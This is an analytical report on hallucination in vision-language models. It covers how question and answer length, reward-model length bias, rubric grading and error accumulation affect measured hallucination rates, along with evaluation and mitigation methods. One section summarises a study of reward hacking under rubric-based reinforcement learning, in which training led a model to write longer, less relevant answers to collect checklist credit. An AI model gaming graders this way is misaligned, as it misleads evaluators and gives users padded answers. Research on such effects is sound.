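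This fall is strange, because the search was supposed to find mutations that increase hallucination. Leaving these questions unchanged would have produced far more failures. The search may have fallen short partly because at least 1,008 of the 1,024 policies got only one trial, on four questions. The stacked constraints may also have helped the models. An instruction to answer only from visible content, for example, could prompt a model to say that the image doesn't contain the answer. If so, some additions to a question reduce hallucination, but this is a guess without results for each mutation. In the Dynamic setting, GPT-5.2's rate on the same questions rose to 91%.

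The mutations may also have changed some of the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues designed them to preserve the meaning of each question, but they report no human check of the altered versions. One image mutation can add a logo or sticker. If a model then mentions the object on the sticker, its answer may be true of the altered picture but wrong according to the original label. In a subtler example, the question "What color is the car in the image?" becomes the slightly shorter "At dusk, what color is the car?", and the software also darkens the picture. The expected answer is still "Blue", although the car may now be harder to see.

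Some of UniHall's original questions are long, and models fail on some of these. One asks the model to read the text on a greeting card as part of a story about an autumn afternoon. Two Gemini 3 models correctly read "FELICIDADES", while LLaVA-v1.6-34B answered "FELIZ NAVIDAD", which means "Merry Christmas". Zhou and colleagues think that the card's festive colours and the mention of a ceremony misled it. In another question, a story about a secretive warehouse comes before a request to read the label on a box. Gemini 3 Flash read the label correctly, but Gemini 3 Pro made up details about the cargo. These examples fit the idea that a story can distract a model from the image, but testing it would require asking the same models to read the card and the label without the stories.

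### How wordy answers affect the score

A longer question may also raise the measured hallucination rate by prompting a longer answer. The size of this effect depends on what the researchers count.

For a yes-or-no question, GHR counts an answer as a hallucination if it matches the wrong answer. For an open-ended question, the scoring system first compares the model's answer with a list of wrong answers that annotators wrote in advance. If the answer resembles one of them, or a GPT model judges that it does, the system marks the whole answer as hallucinated. The system checks for a match with the correct answer only after this step, so a wordy answer can contain the right information and still be marked as hallucinated because of one wrong detail.

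Zhou and colleagues also use two measures that break an answer into separate claims. The breakdown hallucination rate (BHR) is the share of an answer's claims that are unsupported or contradicted. Software checks each claim against the reference answers, the instructions, outside knowledge and facts about the image. The structured hallucination rate (SHR) uses GPT models to separate and judge the claims, and gives each a severity score. GHR is an answer-level rate, while BHR and SHR are claim-level rates, so adding true claims to a partly false answer can lower its BHR and SHR but not its GHR.

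This difference seems to matter in practice when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are compared on open-ended questions. Gemini had a higher GHR than GPT-5.2 (40.2% against 32.1%) but did slightly better on the claim-level measures, with a BHR of 68.3% against 69.1% and an SHR of 60.4% against 64.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to Gemini's wordier answers. This is plausible, but they do not report the length of the answers.

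The claim-level measures agreed with human judgements less often than a score for the whole answer did. In the researchers' comparison, GHR agreed with people in 74% of cases, BHR in 64% and SHR in 62%. The whole-answer score, a GPT model's rating of the severity of hallucination from 0 to 10, agreed in 80%. GHR flagged 90.5% of the answers that people considered hallucinated, but its reported scores imply that people found no hallucination in about 45% of the answers it flagged.

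GHR can also miss invented details. The system marks an answer as acceptable if none of its tests apply, and the annotators supplied an average of only 0.84 wrong answers per question, so a false claim that doesn't resemble any of them can pass. Accuracy is not an independent check on GHR. Zhou and colleagues report that fuzzing lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 0.702 to 0.635 while its GHR rose from 0.298 to 0.365, so the two measures add up to exactly 1 both before and after fuzzing.

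Zhou and colleagues report only GHR for the fuzzing tests. If the fuzzed questions drew longer answers, GHR could have risen even if each claim was as reliable as before. They acknowledge that "longer contexts often induce longer answers and thus more opportunities for hallucination", and recommend taking context length into account and using measures that depend less on wordiness. But they don't report answer lengths before and after fuzzing, so their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

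In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that much earlier models, such as MiniGPT4, also sometimes wrote long descriptions of an image instead of following the user's instruction. Some descriptions included things that were not in the image, such as a dog playing with a ball. The researchers suspected that one cause was training on long, computer-generated texts that mentioned objects missing from the images. For their own training set, LRV-Instruction, they told GPT-4 to keep its answers under 30 words.

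Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to score relevance and accuracy separately, which distinguishes answers that stray from the question from answers that misdescribe the image. Applying both scores to the short and long versions of the UniHall questions, and counting the claims in each answer, would show whether the longer questions made answers less relevant, made individual claims less accurate, or only increased the number of claims.

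## Why a long question draws a long, point-by-point answer

Zhou and colleagues suspected that longer questions lead to longer answers, which leave more room for error. Few researchers have measured this link directly, and the most closely related experiments have produced conflicting results.

### Question length and answer length

*HoWToBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write, reports that models wrote longer texts when the prompts were longer. In a linear fit, each extra prompt token was associated with 1.4 extra output tokens on one group of tasks and 6.1 on another. But the prompts were for different pieces of writing, and a prompt with more material may simply require a longer text.

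An experiment on multimodal models in *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) comes closer to holding the required content fixed. The researchers gave each model an image followed by the question text, which appeared either once or twice. Repeating the text doubled its length without adding any new clause, constraint or fact. The table shows the average answer length in characters across 12 benchmarks.

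| Model | Text once | Text twice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 562 | 592 | +5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1,176 | 1,232 | +4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 642 | 617 | −3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 493 | 468 | −5.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 5,494 | 5,518 | +0.4% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 8,013 | 7,698 | −3.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 379 | 375 | −1.1% |

Repeating the text changed answer length only slightly, and four of the seven models wrote less. Repeating the image instead had a bigger effect on some models, and shortened Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers by 17%. More words alone therefore don't seem to produce a longer answer. New clauses or demands still might, since repeating the text added none.

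A shorter question can even draw a longer answer. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other small words from questions on five text-only benchmarks. "Is there a knife on the table?" would become "Is there knife table?" This cut about 15 tokens from the average question, but Claude Haiku 4.5's answers grew by 9.9 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 12.9 and GPT-5.4's by 18.0. GPT-4o's barely changed. These answers grew even though the researchers had lowered the length limit from 400 tokens to 300. Accuracy also fell, so the shortened questions were probably harder to understand.

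None of these experiments measured how much a model wrote as researchers added clauses or demands to a question about an image without changing the correct answer. The evidence that long questions draw long answers is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from text-only models and from the way developers train them.

### What models learn from example answers

During instruction tuning, a model learns to respond to requests from example questions and answers. In *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*, Jing, Fei and Lu (2025) sorted the examples used to tune LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, by how strictly they fix the form of the answer. Of the examples with images, 158,000, or about a quarter, are open-ended conversations. The rest call for a word or phrase, a choice between options, a short caption or the location of an object.

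A model trained on this mixture can learn to answer some kinds of request with one word and others with a paragraph. But the kind of request is not the same as its length. One open-ended example, "What is the overall theme of the decoration on the table?", has eleven words, and its answer is two full sentences about flower motifs and colours. A multiple-choice question with all its options written out can be much longer and still call for a single letter.

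This suggests one way a longer question could change the answer. "Is there a knife on the table?" resembles the training examples with one-word answers. The version that first mentions the sister's bread and the six guests reads more like part of a conversation, so it might draw a conversational reply, although the correct answer is still one word. Jing and colleagues did not test this.

Training data can change how much a model writes in reply to the same questions. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, compared small vision-language models on 20 benchmarks. The models trained on its concise examples wrote about 30 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B wrote 1,284. DatologyAI's 4-billion-parameter model was nearly as accurate as Qwen's, at 69.1% compared with 70.4%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the examples,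 because Qwen3.5-4B also reasons step by step before it answers. DatologyAI therefore trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the uncurated version of its data. The reported costs and accuracies imply that the curated model's answers were about half as long as the uncurated model's.

Reinforcement learning can also make answers longer or shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers became much shorter when researchers trained it on the ViRL39k dataset, but grew when they added a dataset of mathematics problems. The paper's explanation is that a model learns to write more if long answers are more likely to earn the reward for being correct, and less if short ones are.

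### Rewards for length and lists

Developers often train a chatbot on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A reward model first learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose longer answers, the reward model can learn to give an answer a higher score just because it is longer.

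There is good evidence that this happens in text-only models. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), an account of how developers trained the ChatGLM chatbot, notes that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers. The developers tried to correct for this by grouping pairs of answers by their difference in length and balancing each group. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models were most confident about pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer, and that the models' confident mistakes usually favoured length. DatologyAI, describing the same line of research, reports that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training in chatbots.

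Layout has a similar effect. The models examined in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) all strongly preferred answers with lists, bold text and exclamation marks. A preference for lists could turn an answer into a series of points even when one sentence would do.

Developers can reduce the bias towards length. A reward model that always favours the longer answer does well on pairs where that answer is better and badly on pairs where the shorter one is better. The method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) made a reward model's accuracy on these two groups more equal. The bias may therefore be stronger in some chatbots than in others.

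Much less is known about multimodal models. DatologyAI cites evidence that multimodal models used as judges also favour long answers, but it knows of no clean vision-language equivalent of the length-only reward experiment.

A general reward for length also can't explain the whole link, because it would lengthen the answers to short questions too. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Some prompts were nearly empty, such as "help" or a row of punctuation marks, while others asked for a single fact or a one-line command. Models often responded to nearly empty prompts with unrequested content, and added explanations when asked for one line of code. The typical excess length differed between models by a factor of ten or more. Preference training could explain the link only if the reward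 for length had more effect when the question is long.

### Checklists that reward coverage

Checklist grading could explain why longer questions draw longer answers. Each clause or constraint in a question can become a checklist item, so a question with more parts gives a model more chances to earn credit by writing more.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides such checklists, known as rubrics, for 101 research tasks, with 20 to 43 criteria per task. Some criteria concern whether the answer addresses every part of the request. Others reward information that nobody requested but that an informed reader would expect, such as the side effects or cost of a medical treatment. Others subtract points for irrelevant or wordy material.

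Sharma and colleagues graded reports from three research assistants, Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity. Longer reports from Gemini and ChatGPT tended to score higher, but the correlations were only about 0.24 to 0.28, so length accounts for about 6–8% of the variation in scores. Perplexity wrote the shortest reports and had the weakest correlation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that fuller answers may meet more criteria, or that graders may favour length even when they check one criterion at a time. To separate these explanations, they call for experiments that vary an answer's length while keeping its information the same.

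A rubric can have a larger effect when a model trains on its scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, on medical questions. Another model decided which rubric criteria each answer met. In their data, all the criteria have positive weights, so the reward simplifies to

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

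where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Most criteria rewarded an answer for including something, such as at least three symptoms, a particular fact or advice to see a doctor. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. An extra sentence could therefore easily earn credit and rarely lost any.

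During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, longer answers tended to meet more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.525), but length had almost no correlation with meeting absence-based criteria. The questions did not change during training, so they can't have caused the answers to grow.

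The researchers asked three models to rate the answers from 1 to 7, without the rubric, to see whether the longer ones were better. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80. Relevance, the score that comes closest to measuring drift from the question, fell from 5.91 to 4.82. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and relevance fell by only 0.27 points.

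Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They did not test whether changing the balance of the rubric would shorten the answers. They also did not compare short and long questions, so it is still a plausible guess that each added clause in a question draws an added point in the answer. Still, their results show that training can make answers longer, fuller and less relevant at the same time.

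### Writing more when unsure

Uncertainty is another possible cause. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) describes "verbosity compensation", in which a model asked for a concise answer writes one that could be shorter without losing meaning. The paper compares this behaviour to human hesitation.

To measure this, the researchers used questions from five text-only datasets, all with correct answers of at most three words. They told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible and counted every response of more than three tokens as verbose. This test is strict, but the researchers checked 30 samples from each dataset by hand and judged every longer response to be verbose.

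All the models gave some verbose responses. Llama 3 70B did so least often, averaging 13.6%. GPT-4o averaged 29.4%. The abstract's figure of 50.4% for GPT-4 is actually GPT-4o's rate on a single dataset of questions about books and films. The paper's average of 74.2% for Mistral 7B must be wrong, because the rates for the five datasets average 53.6% and none is above 64%.

Zhang and colleagues found five patterns in the verbose responses that were not fully correct: models repeated the question, answered vaguely, added details, added formatting or listed several possible answers. For example, when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model replied, "Pig, donkey, rabbit". The correct answer was bunny costumes. Listing several answers can raise the chance of including the right one, but the user still has to work out which it is.

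Verbose responses were less accurate on average. The share of the correct answer's words that they contained was about 12 percentage points lower, even though extra words can't reduce this score. The gap was largest for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers, at 27.6 points. In a few cases, verbose responses scored higher.

The researchers also found that uncertainty rose with the length of the response in the four models they measured. They suggest that this link starts with the first word. When a model is confident, one informative word has a much higher probability than the rest. When it isn't, the probabilities are more even, and the model may begin with a safe word that repeats the question. That word usually can't end a sentence, so the model has to continue.

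Their remedy is a cascade of models. A weaker model answers first, and if its response is too long, the software discards it and sends the question to a stronger one. With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, 16.6% of answers to the questions about research papers were verbose, compared with 63.8% for Mistral alone and 31.8% for GPT-4o alone. The cascade replaces verbose answers but doesn't make either model less likely to write them.

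Later experiments with images partly support the link between length and uncertainty. In *LongPerceptualThoughts* (2025), a fine-tuned vision-language model wrote longer answers to the questions it had found harder before fine-tuning. A researcher who makes a question both longer and harder could therefore mistake the effect of difficulty for an effect of length.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested eleven vision-language models and sorted each model's answers into five groups by length. When the models received all the visual evidence at once, accuracy was 55.8% for the shortest group, rose to 58.9% for the middle group and fell to 40.8% for the longest. When the evidence arrived over several turns of conversation, accuracy fell steadily with length, from 49.3% to 41.0%. A moderate amount of explanation seems to help when the model has the whole scene. The paper recommends treating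 an answer that is unusually long for a given model as a sign that the model lacks evidence.

If uncertainty drives length, a longer question should draw a longer response only when it makes the answer harder to find. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) reports results that fit this account. Researchers used a text-only model in a mode that writes out its reasoning, and gave it extra information with each question. Misleading information drew much longer responses than irrelevant or helpful information, and helpful information drew the shortest. The stripped questions in Adeyemi and colleagues' experiment also fit, since they were shorter but less clear. On this account, telling a model that a chef sees a knife on the table would lengthen its response more than telling it when the bakery opens.

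### How the answer drifts

Suppose that a user mentions the bread and the guests before asking whether there is a knife on the table. A model that treats every clause as something to address might write:

- The bread is on the cutting board.
- One cup will not be enough for six guests.
- The red apples could serve as a snack.
- A serrated knife works best on fresh bread.

Each point responds to something in the prompt, and all four are true or reasonable. But the user wanted a yes or a no, and the answer contains neither. The last point is misleading because it mentions a knife without saying there isn't one in the picture. If the model added "There is no knife on the table" at the end, the answer would be correct, but the user would have to read four other points first.

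One way to measure such drift is to split an answer into statements and count those that help to answer the question. *WinSyn* (2026), a method for testing question-answering systems in companies, scores relevance like this:

$$\text{relevance}=\frac{\text{relevant statements}}{\text{all statements}}$$

The drift is then 1 minus the relevance. The grader marks a statement as superfluous if the question doesn't need it, even if it is true. The four-point answer about the kitchen would score 0% for relevance, or 20% with the sentence about the knife added. A bare "No" would score 100%, but so would "I don't know", which the grading instructions count as relevant. An experimenter therefore also needs to check whether the answer contains the yes or no.

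An answer's relevance score depends on which version of the question the grader uses. A list of what is on the table, for example, is relevant only if the user asked for one. An experiment on lengthened questions should report two scores. Grading against the lengthened question measures how far the answer drifts from what the user asked, and grading against the original shows how much of the answer went to the added demands.

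Answer length is a poor substitute for either score. Borisov and colleagues count the characters an answer has beyond the shortest sufficient one. If "No" is sufficient, then "No, there is no knife on the table." has 33 extra characters but doesn't stray from the question.

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) illustrates the same point with text that models wrote before their final answers. The researchers used a separate model to score how closely this text matched the question in meaning. For one multiple-choice question, a 144-word passage scored 0.831 and a four-word passage scored 0.310, and both led to the correct answer. These scores are quick to compute but harder to interpret than a count of statements, because a passage that only repeats the question could score well and four words may be too few to compare fairly.

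A yes-or-no check for irrelevant content, like one in *Can Vision Language Models Be Adaptive in Mathematics Education?* (2026), would score an answer with one irrelevant sentence the same as an answer with ten.

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss drift completely. *SMILE* (2025) instructs its human graders to accept a correct answer even if it includes other information, whether or not that information is factual. In the example given, a model is asked which brand of soda is in a picture. It correctly answers Coca-Cola, then adds that the drink is the world's most popular soda and comes in more than 60 flavours.

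## Why longer answers contain more false statements

Even if a model were equally reliable in every sentence, it would make more false statements in a longer answer, because each added claim is another chance to be wrong. If it also becomes less reliable as it writes, the number of errors grows faster than the length of the answer. Both effects raise the share of answers that contain an error, so they are easy to confuse.

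### The arithmetic

Suppose that every claim has the same probability p of being false, and that an error in one claim doesn't affect the others. An answer with n claims then contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each claim in an answer has an independent 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is 8.7% for an answer with three claims and 36.7% for one with fifteen. The expected number of false claims rises from 0.09 to 0.45, even though the rate per claim stays at 3%.

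If claims become less reliable further into the answer, claim i has its own probability p_i, and the formula becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The table compares a constant rate of 3% with a rate that doubles to 6% after the third claim.

| Claims in the answer | Constant rate: answers with an error | Constant rate: false claims | Rising rate: answers with an error | Rising rate: false claims |
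|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7% | 3.0% | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 3.0% | 40.8% | 5.1% |
| 15 | 36.7% | 3.0% | 56.6% | 5.4% |

The answer-level rate rises either way, so it can't show whether the model has become less reliable. A rise in the claim-level rate can.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and they may not be. A model that mentions a knife that isn't in the image may then describe its handle. Errors then cluster in fewer answers, so the answer-level rate is lower than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, 3% of answers would be entirely false and the rest entirely true, and the answer-level rate would be 3% at any length.

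### Both rates rise with length

In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues measured both rates for descriptions of different lengths. They gave 12 vision-language models the same 256 photographs from MSCOCO and 25 different instructions to describe them. For each instruction, they calculated the average description length, the share of object mentions that were false, and the share of descriptions with at least one false object. The last two are the CHAIR scores, applied to whole descriptions instead of sentences.

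Both rates rose with average length in all 12 models. The correlation between length and the share of false mentions ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. The table gives the rates for five of the models at 20 and 80 words. The researchers read these values off a straight line fitted to each model's 25 results.

| Model | False object mentions, 20 words | False object mentions, 80 words | Descriptions with a false object, 20 words | Descriptions with a false object, 80 words |
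|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 4.3% | 7.1% | 8.0% | 21.8% |
| LLaVA | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 32.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 2.4% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 37.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 8.2% | 48.6% |
| Otter | 8.8% | 20.5% | 15.3% | 59.0% |

Across the 12 models, the share of false mentions was 1.4 to 4.5 times as high at 80 words as at 20. A constant error rate per object would have kept this share the same, so the models were less reliable per object when they wrote more.

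The lines don't show why. An instruction that produces an 80-word description probably asks for more detail than one that produces a 20-word description, and a request for detail could lead a model to describe small or half-hidden objects, which are harder to identify. Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions affect hallucination mainly through the length of the description, but the instruction and the length changed together in their experiment.

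Their evaluation method, LeHaCE, uses the fitted line to compare models at the same length:

$$r(\ell)=\alpha+\beta\ell$$

Here r is the hallucination rate, ℓ is the length in words, α is the intercept and β is the increase in the rate for each extra word. Comparing models at equal length can change their ranking. InstructBLIP had the lowest share of false mentions at 20 words, but Gemini-Pro-Vision had the lowest at 80 words. An average over all instructions would favour one or the other depending on how much the instructions made them write.

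LeHaCE needs several instructions to fit a reliable line. With only three, it was sometimes less consistent than a simple average, but with five or more it was more consistent for all 12 models on the MSCOCO photographs.

The same approach could test why longer questions lead to more errors. An experimenter would fit one line relating errors to answer length for the original questions and another for the lengthened ones. If the two lines coincide, the longer questions add errors only by drawing longer answers. If the second line is higher, something else in the longer questions, such as a false premise, adds errors even when the answers are equally long.

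### Running out of true things to add

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, looked for a cause behind the effect of length. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 to describe 500 MSCOCO photographs, and recorded the relative position of each object in the answer:

$$\text{position}=\frac{\text{place of the object's word in the answer}}{\text{length of the answer}}$$

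All three models tended to mention false objects later in their answers than true ones. One explanation is that uncertainty builds up with every word the model writes. If that were the only cause, the position of the errors shouldn't depend much on how much the picture shows or on what the user has already described. The researchers therefore varied both.

In one test, researchers cropped 50 photographs to a central square with about a third of the original area and relabelled the remaining objects by hand. In another, they added two true sentences about the image to the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. In both tests, false objects appeared earlier in the model's descriptions.

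The second test made the prompt longer as well as more informative. To separate the effects of length and information, Zheng and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt, all with four sentences. One only asked for a description and was padded with filler, such as saying that the details didn't have to be important. The other two began "I already know that", gave one or two true sentences about the image, and asked for any other details. False objects appeared earlier in the answers when the prompt revealed more about the image.

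The researchers attribute this to models having learned to produce descriptions that are complete and coherent, meaning that they fit what came before without repeating it. Suppose a user mentions the bread, the cutting board and the apples on a kitchen table, then asks what else is there. The model can mention the cup that is also there. If it continues, it has to repeat itself, describe finer details or name something new, which may be a napkin that isn't there.

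This account would also apply to some longer questions. If a user describes most of a picture before asking an open question about it, the model has fewer true things left to add. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, relevant context raised accuracy, but the questions were multiple-choice or yes-or-no and did not call for further detail.

The controlled prompts have two weaknesses. The prompt with no facts asks for a description of the whole image, while the others ask for the rest of it, so the task changes along with the amount of information. The comparison between one fact and two is less affected by this change. The prompts also differ in word count, although they have the same number of sentences.

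A more serious limit is that the experiment measures where false objects appear, not how many there are. For example, a description of six equally long sentences might have a false object in the middle of the fourth, at a relative position of about 0.6. If the user has already supplied the content of the first two sentences and the model skips them, the same object is in the middle of the second of four sentences, at about 0.4, but the number of errors hasn't changed.

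Another experiment suggests that something about an image, or the scene it evokes, makes models likely to name particular false objects. The researchers gave the models each image with five different prompts. On average, about 30% of the false objects, counted once per answer, appeared in only one of the five answers. The rest appeared in at least two, even though the prompts and the preceding text differed.

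Zheng and colleagues also compared attention maps, which show where in the image a model attends as it writes an object's name. Attention was concentrated on the relevant part of the image for real objects but more scattered for hallucinated ones, and the maps of two hallucinated objects in the same answer tended to be similar. The researchers suggest that attention scatters because the model is searching for something new that is consistent with the earlier text. But if the model mentions a napkin that isn't in the image, there is no relevant region to attend to, so the map might be scattered whatever led to the mention.

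### A remedy that leaves length unchanged

The resemblance between attention maps is useful for detecting errors even if its cause is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues built it into a method called HalTrapper, which has three steps:

1. When the model is about to end its description, the software adds "There is also", so that the model names one more object. This object is likely to be false. The software then marks earlier objects with similar attention maps as suspects.
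2. The software asks the model to imagine what lies outside the frame in eight directions and to explain each guess. Objects that the model often imagines, but doesn't cite as visible evidence, become suspects too.
3. The model writes a new description while the software lowers the scores of the suspects.

For the last step, the software computes each possible next word's score twice, once with the normal input and once with the list of suspects inserted after the image. It combines them as

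$$s=(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{normal}}-\alpha\,s_{\text{suspects}}$$

The researchers set α to 1. If "napkin" scores 5 normally and 7 with the list, its final score is 3. If "cup" scores 4 both times, its final score is 4, so "cup" now ranks above "napkin".

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, HalTrapper lowered the share of descriptions with a false object from 52.2% to 41.6%, and the share of object mentions that were false from 14.6% to 11.9%. The average length hardly changed (100.8 to 100.0), and the descriptions covered almost the same share of the objects in the images. Long descriptions can therefore become more accurate without getting shorter.

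The gains were smaller for newer models on AMBER, a test with more detailed labels. The share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 50.3% to 46.1% for Qwen2-VL and from 37.5% to 32.7% for Janus Pro 7B. GPT-4o also rated the accuracy of 50 of LLaVA's descriptions from 1 to 10, counting errors in colour, number and position as well as false objects. The average rating rose only from 6.06 to 6.12. The method removes false objects but may do little about other errors.

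Zheng and colleagues treat HalTrapper's success as further support for their explanation, but the support is limited because lowering the score of a likely false object would help regardless of why the model would mention it. In the abstract, they deny that length itself causes the risk, but elsewhere they call context a potential factor, which fits their evidence better.

### When one error leads to another

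Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, found a similar pattern in image descriptions. As a description went on, models mentioned fewer objects that were in the image and more that were not. To test whether early errors contribute to later ones, the researchers removed the false objects from the second sentence. The sentences that followed then had fewer false objects and more real ones. Correcting the third sentence had a similar effect.

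Changing one sentence altered the reliability of the next, which is evidence against independence. This result also reconciles the paper's claims that hallucinations mostly emerge early and that they increase with length, since the first false object can come early and make others more likely. But a corrected second sentence may differ from the original in other ways, for example by giving the model a better starting point for describing what is there.

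Peng and colleagues used this finding to design a training method called SENTINEL. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and two object detectors check whether the objects mentioned are in the image. The model learns to prefer candidates without false objects. The software then adds a correct sentence to the description and repeats the process, so the model practises continuing from accurate text. SENTINEL reduced hallucinations by about 92% on the Object HalBench test and about 65% on AMBER. These reductions don't prove that one error leads to others, because training a model to prefer accurate sentences should help even if every error is independent.

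Researchers can also test the influence of earlier text by hiding the previous turns of a conversation. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDI, a method in which an automated examiner based on a model such as GPT-4o questions another model about an image over several turns. The examiner sometimes asks whether an absent object is in the image, or words a question as if it were. The researchers measured the share of objects mentioned in each turn that didn't match anything labelled in the image.

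Without the conversation history, this share stayed between 21% and 25% after the opening turns. With the history, it started near 26%, rose to about 30–32% within the first third of the conversation and then levelled off at around 30%. Models given the earlier turns also tended to repeat and elaborate on their previous claims, and mentioned fewer new details of the image.

These rates are per claim, so a larger number of claims can't by itself explain the rise. Repetition could explain part of it, because a false object is counted again each time the model mentions it. Li and colleagues suggest that attention to the image may weaken as the conversation gets longer, but they don't test this. The conversation history also contains the examiner's questions, including misleading ones, so the model's earlier errors may not be the only cause. The rate levels off, which is evidence against it rising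 for as long as the model writes.

Human annotations of the same models contradict a simple effect of length. Besides CEDI and single captions, Li and colleagues tested a simpler examiner that also held multi-turn conversations. The table shows the average number of hallucinations per image and per 1,000 characters.

| Model | Measure | Single caption | Simpler conversation | CEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
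| InternVL3-8B | Per image | 1.44 | 2.20 | 6.78 |
| InternVL3-8B | Per 1,000 characters | 2.23 | 0.69 | 2.72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Per image | 1.60 | 7.44 | 9.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Per 1,000 characters | 2.80 | 1.81 | 4.82 |

The simpler conversations contained more errors than the captions in total, but fewer per 1,000 characters. For a third model, the two rates were almost the same. CEDI's conversations had more errors by both measures. The examiner's questions therefore seem to have mattered more than how much the model wrote.

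### Length as a warning sign

If longer answers contain more errors, users could use length to decide which answers to check. Wang and Li (2026) tested this in *HalluCXR* with 856 chest X-rays and six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model to describe all the findings, say whether a particular finding was present, and suggest possible diagnoses, which produced 15,408 answers.

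Answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without one. The rank correlation between length and error was 0.44. The AUC was 0.782, which means that a randomly chosen answer with an error is longer than a randomly chosen answer without one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% if length were unrelated to error.

The error rate didn't rise steadily with length. The table divides the answers into five groups of about equal size.

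| Length group | Answers with an error |
|---|---|
| Shortest fifth (55–173 characters) | 59.1% |
| Second fifth (173–413 characters) | 34.6% |
| Third fifth | 74.7% |
| Fourth fifth | 92.9% |
| Longest fifth (1,881 characters or more) | 97.3% |

Wang and Li attribute the high rate in the shortest group to BiomedCLIP, which matches an X-ray to a fixed list of findings instead of generating free text. Its answers are therefore short whether they are right or wrong.

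Length was also a much weaker predictor of whether an answer was correct for some kinds of request than for others. Its AUC was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for questions about a particular finding, slightly worse than guessing. The answers to questions about a particular finding were mostly short, and differences in their length had little relation to whether they were correct.

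Even the figure for diagnoses is hard to interpret. The five models that write freely made at least one error in 96.5% to 98.8% of these answers, while BiomedCLIP did in 79.1%. By these rates, about two-thirds of the error-free answers came from BiomedCLIP, whose answers to this request averaged 128 characters. The AUC may therefore mostly reflect the difference between BiomedCLIP and the other models.

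Answer length predicted InternVL2's errors with an AUC of 0.908, but that figure combines all three kinds of request. The model's answers to targeted questions averaged 367 characters, with a 33.9% error rate. Its answers to the other two kinds averaged at least 1,399 characters, with an error rate above 97%. Length could therefore predict errors simply because it indicates which kind of request the model received.

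Longer answers were not always more likely to contain an error when the request was the same. For open descriptions, GPT-5.1 wrote an average of 2,084 characters and made at least one error in 86.9% of answers, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1,229 characters and made at least one error in 95.7%.

Wang and Li count omissions, such as failing to mention a fracture, as hallucinations, while this report counts them separately. Omissions make up 30.2% of the errors they counted. A longer answer has more room to mention every finding, so including omissions could make the link between length and false statements look weaker than it is. Their rates are also answer-level, so they rise with length in any case.

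### Harder images and objects that are hard to see

A crowded photograph gives a model more to describe and more to get wrong, so difficult images could cause both long answers and errors. This can't explain the results of Wei and colleagues, because they used the same 256 photographs with every instruction. Wang and Li checked for this effect by grouping their X-rays by the number of findings. Within each group, the AUC for length was between 0.765 and 0.798, about the same as the overall AUC. But the number of findings is only a rough measure of difficulty, and each group still mixed the three kinds of request.

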